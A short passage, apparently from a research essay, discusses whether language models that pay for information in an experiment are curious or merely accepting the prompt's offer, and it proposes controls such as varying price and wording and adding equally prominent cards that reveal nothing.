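A model might buy the information for reasons other than curiosity. Language models often ask questions because a helpful assistant would, and *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) argues that researchers don't yet have a clear account of which of these questions count as curious. A model might also buy the information because the offer makes buying seem expected. Researchers could vary the price and the wording, and include an equally prominent offer of cards that reveal nothing. A model that bought both kinds of card equally often would probably be accepting whatever the prompt offered.
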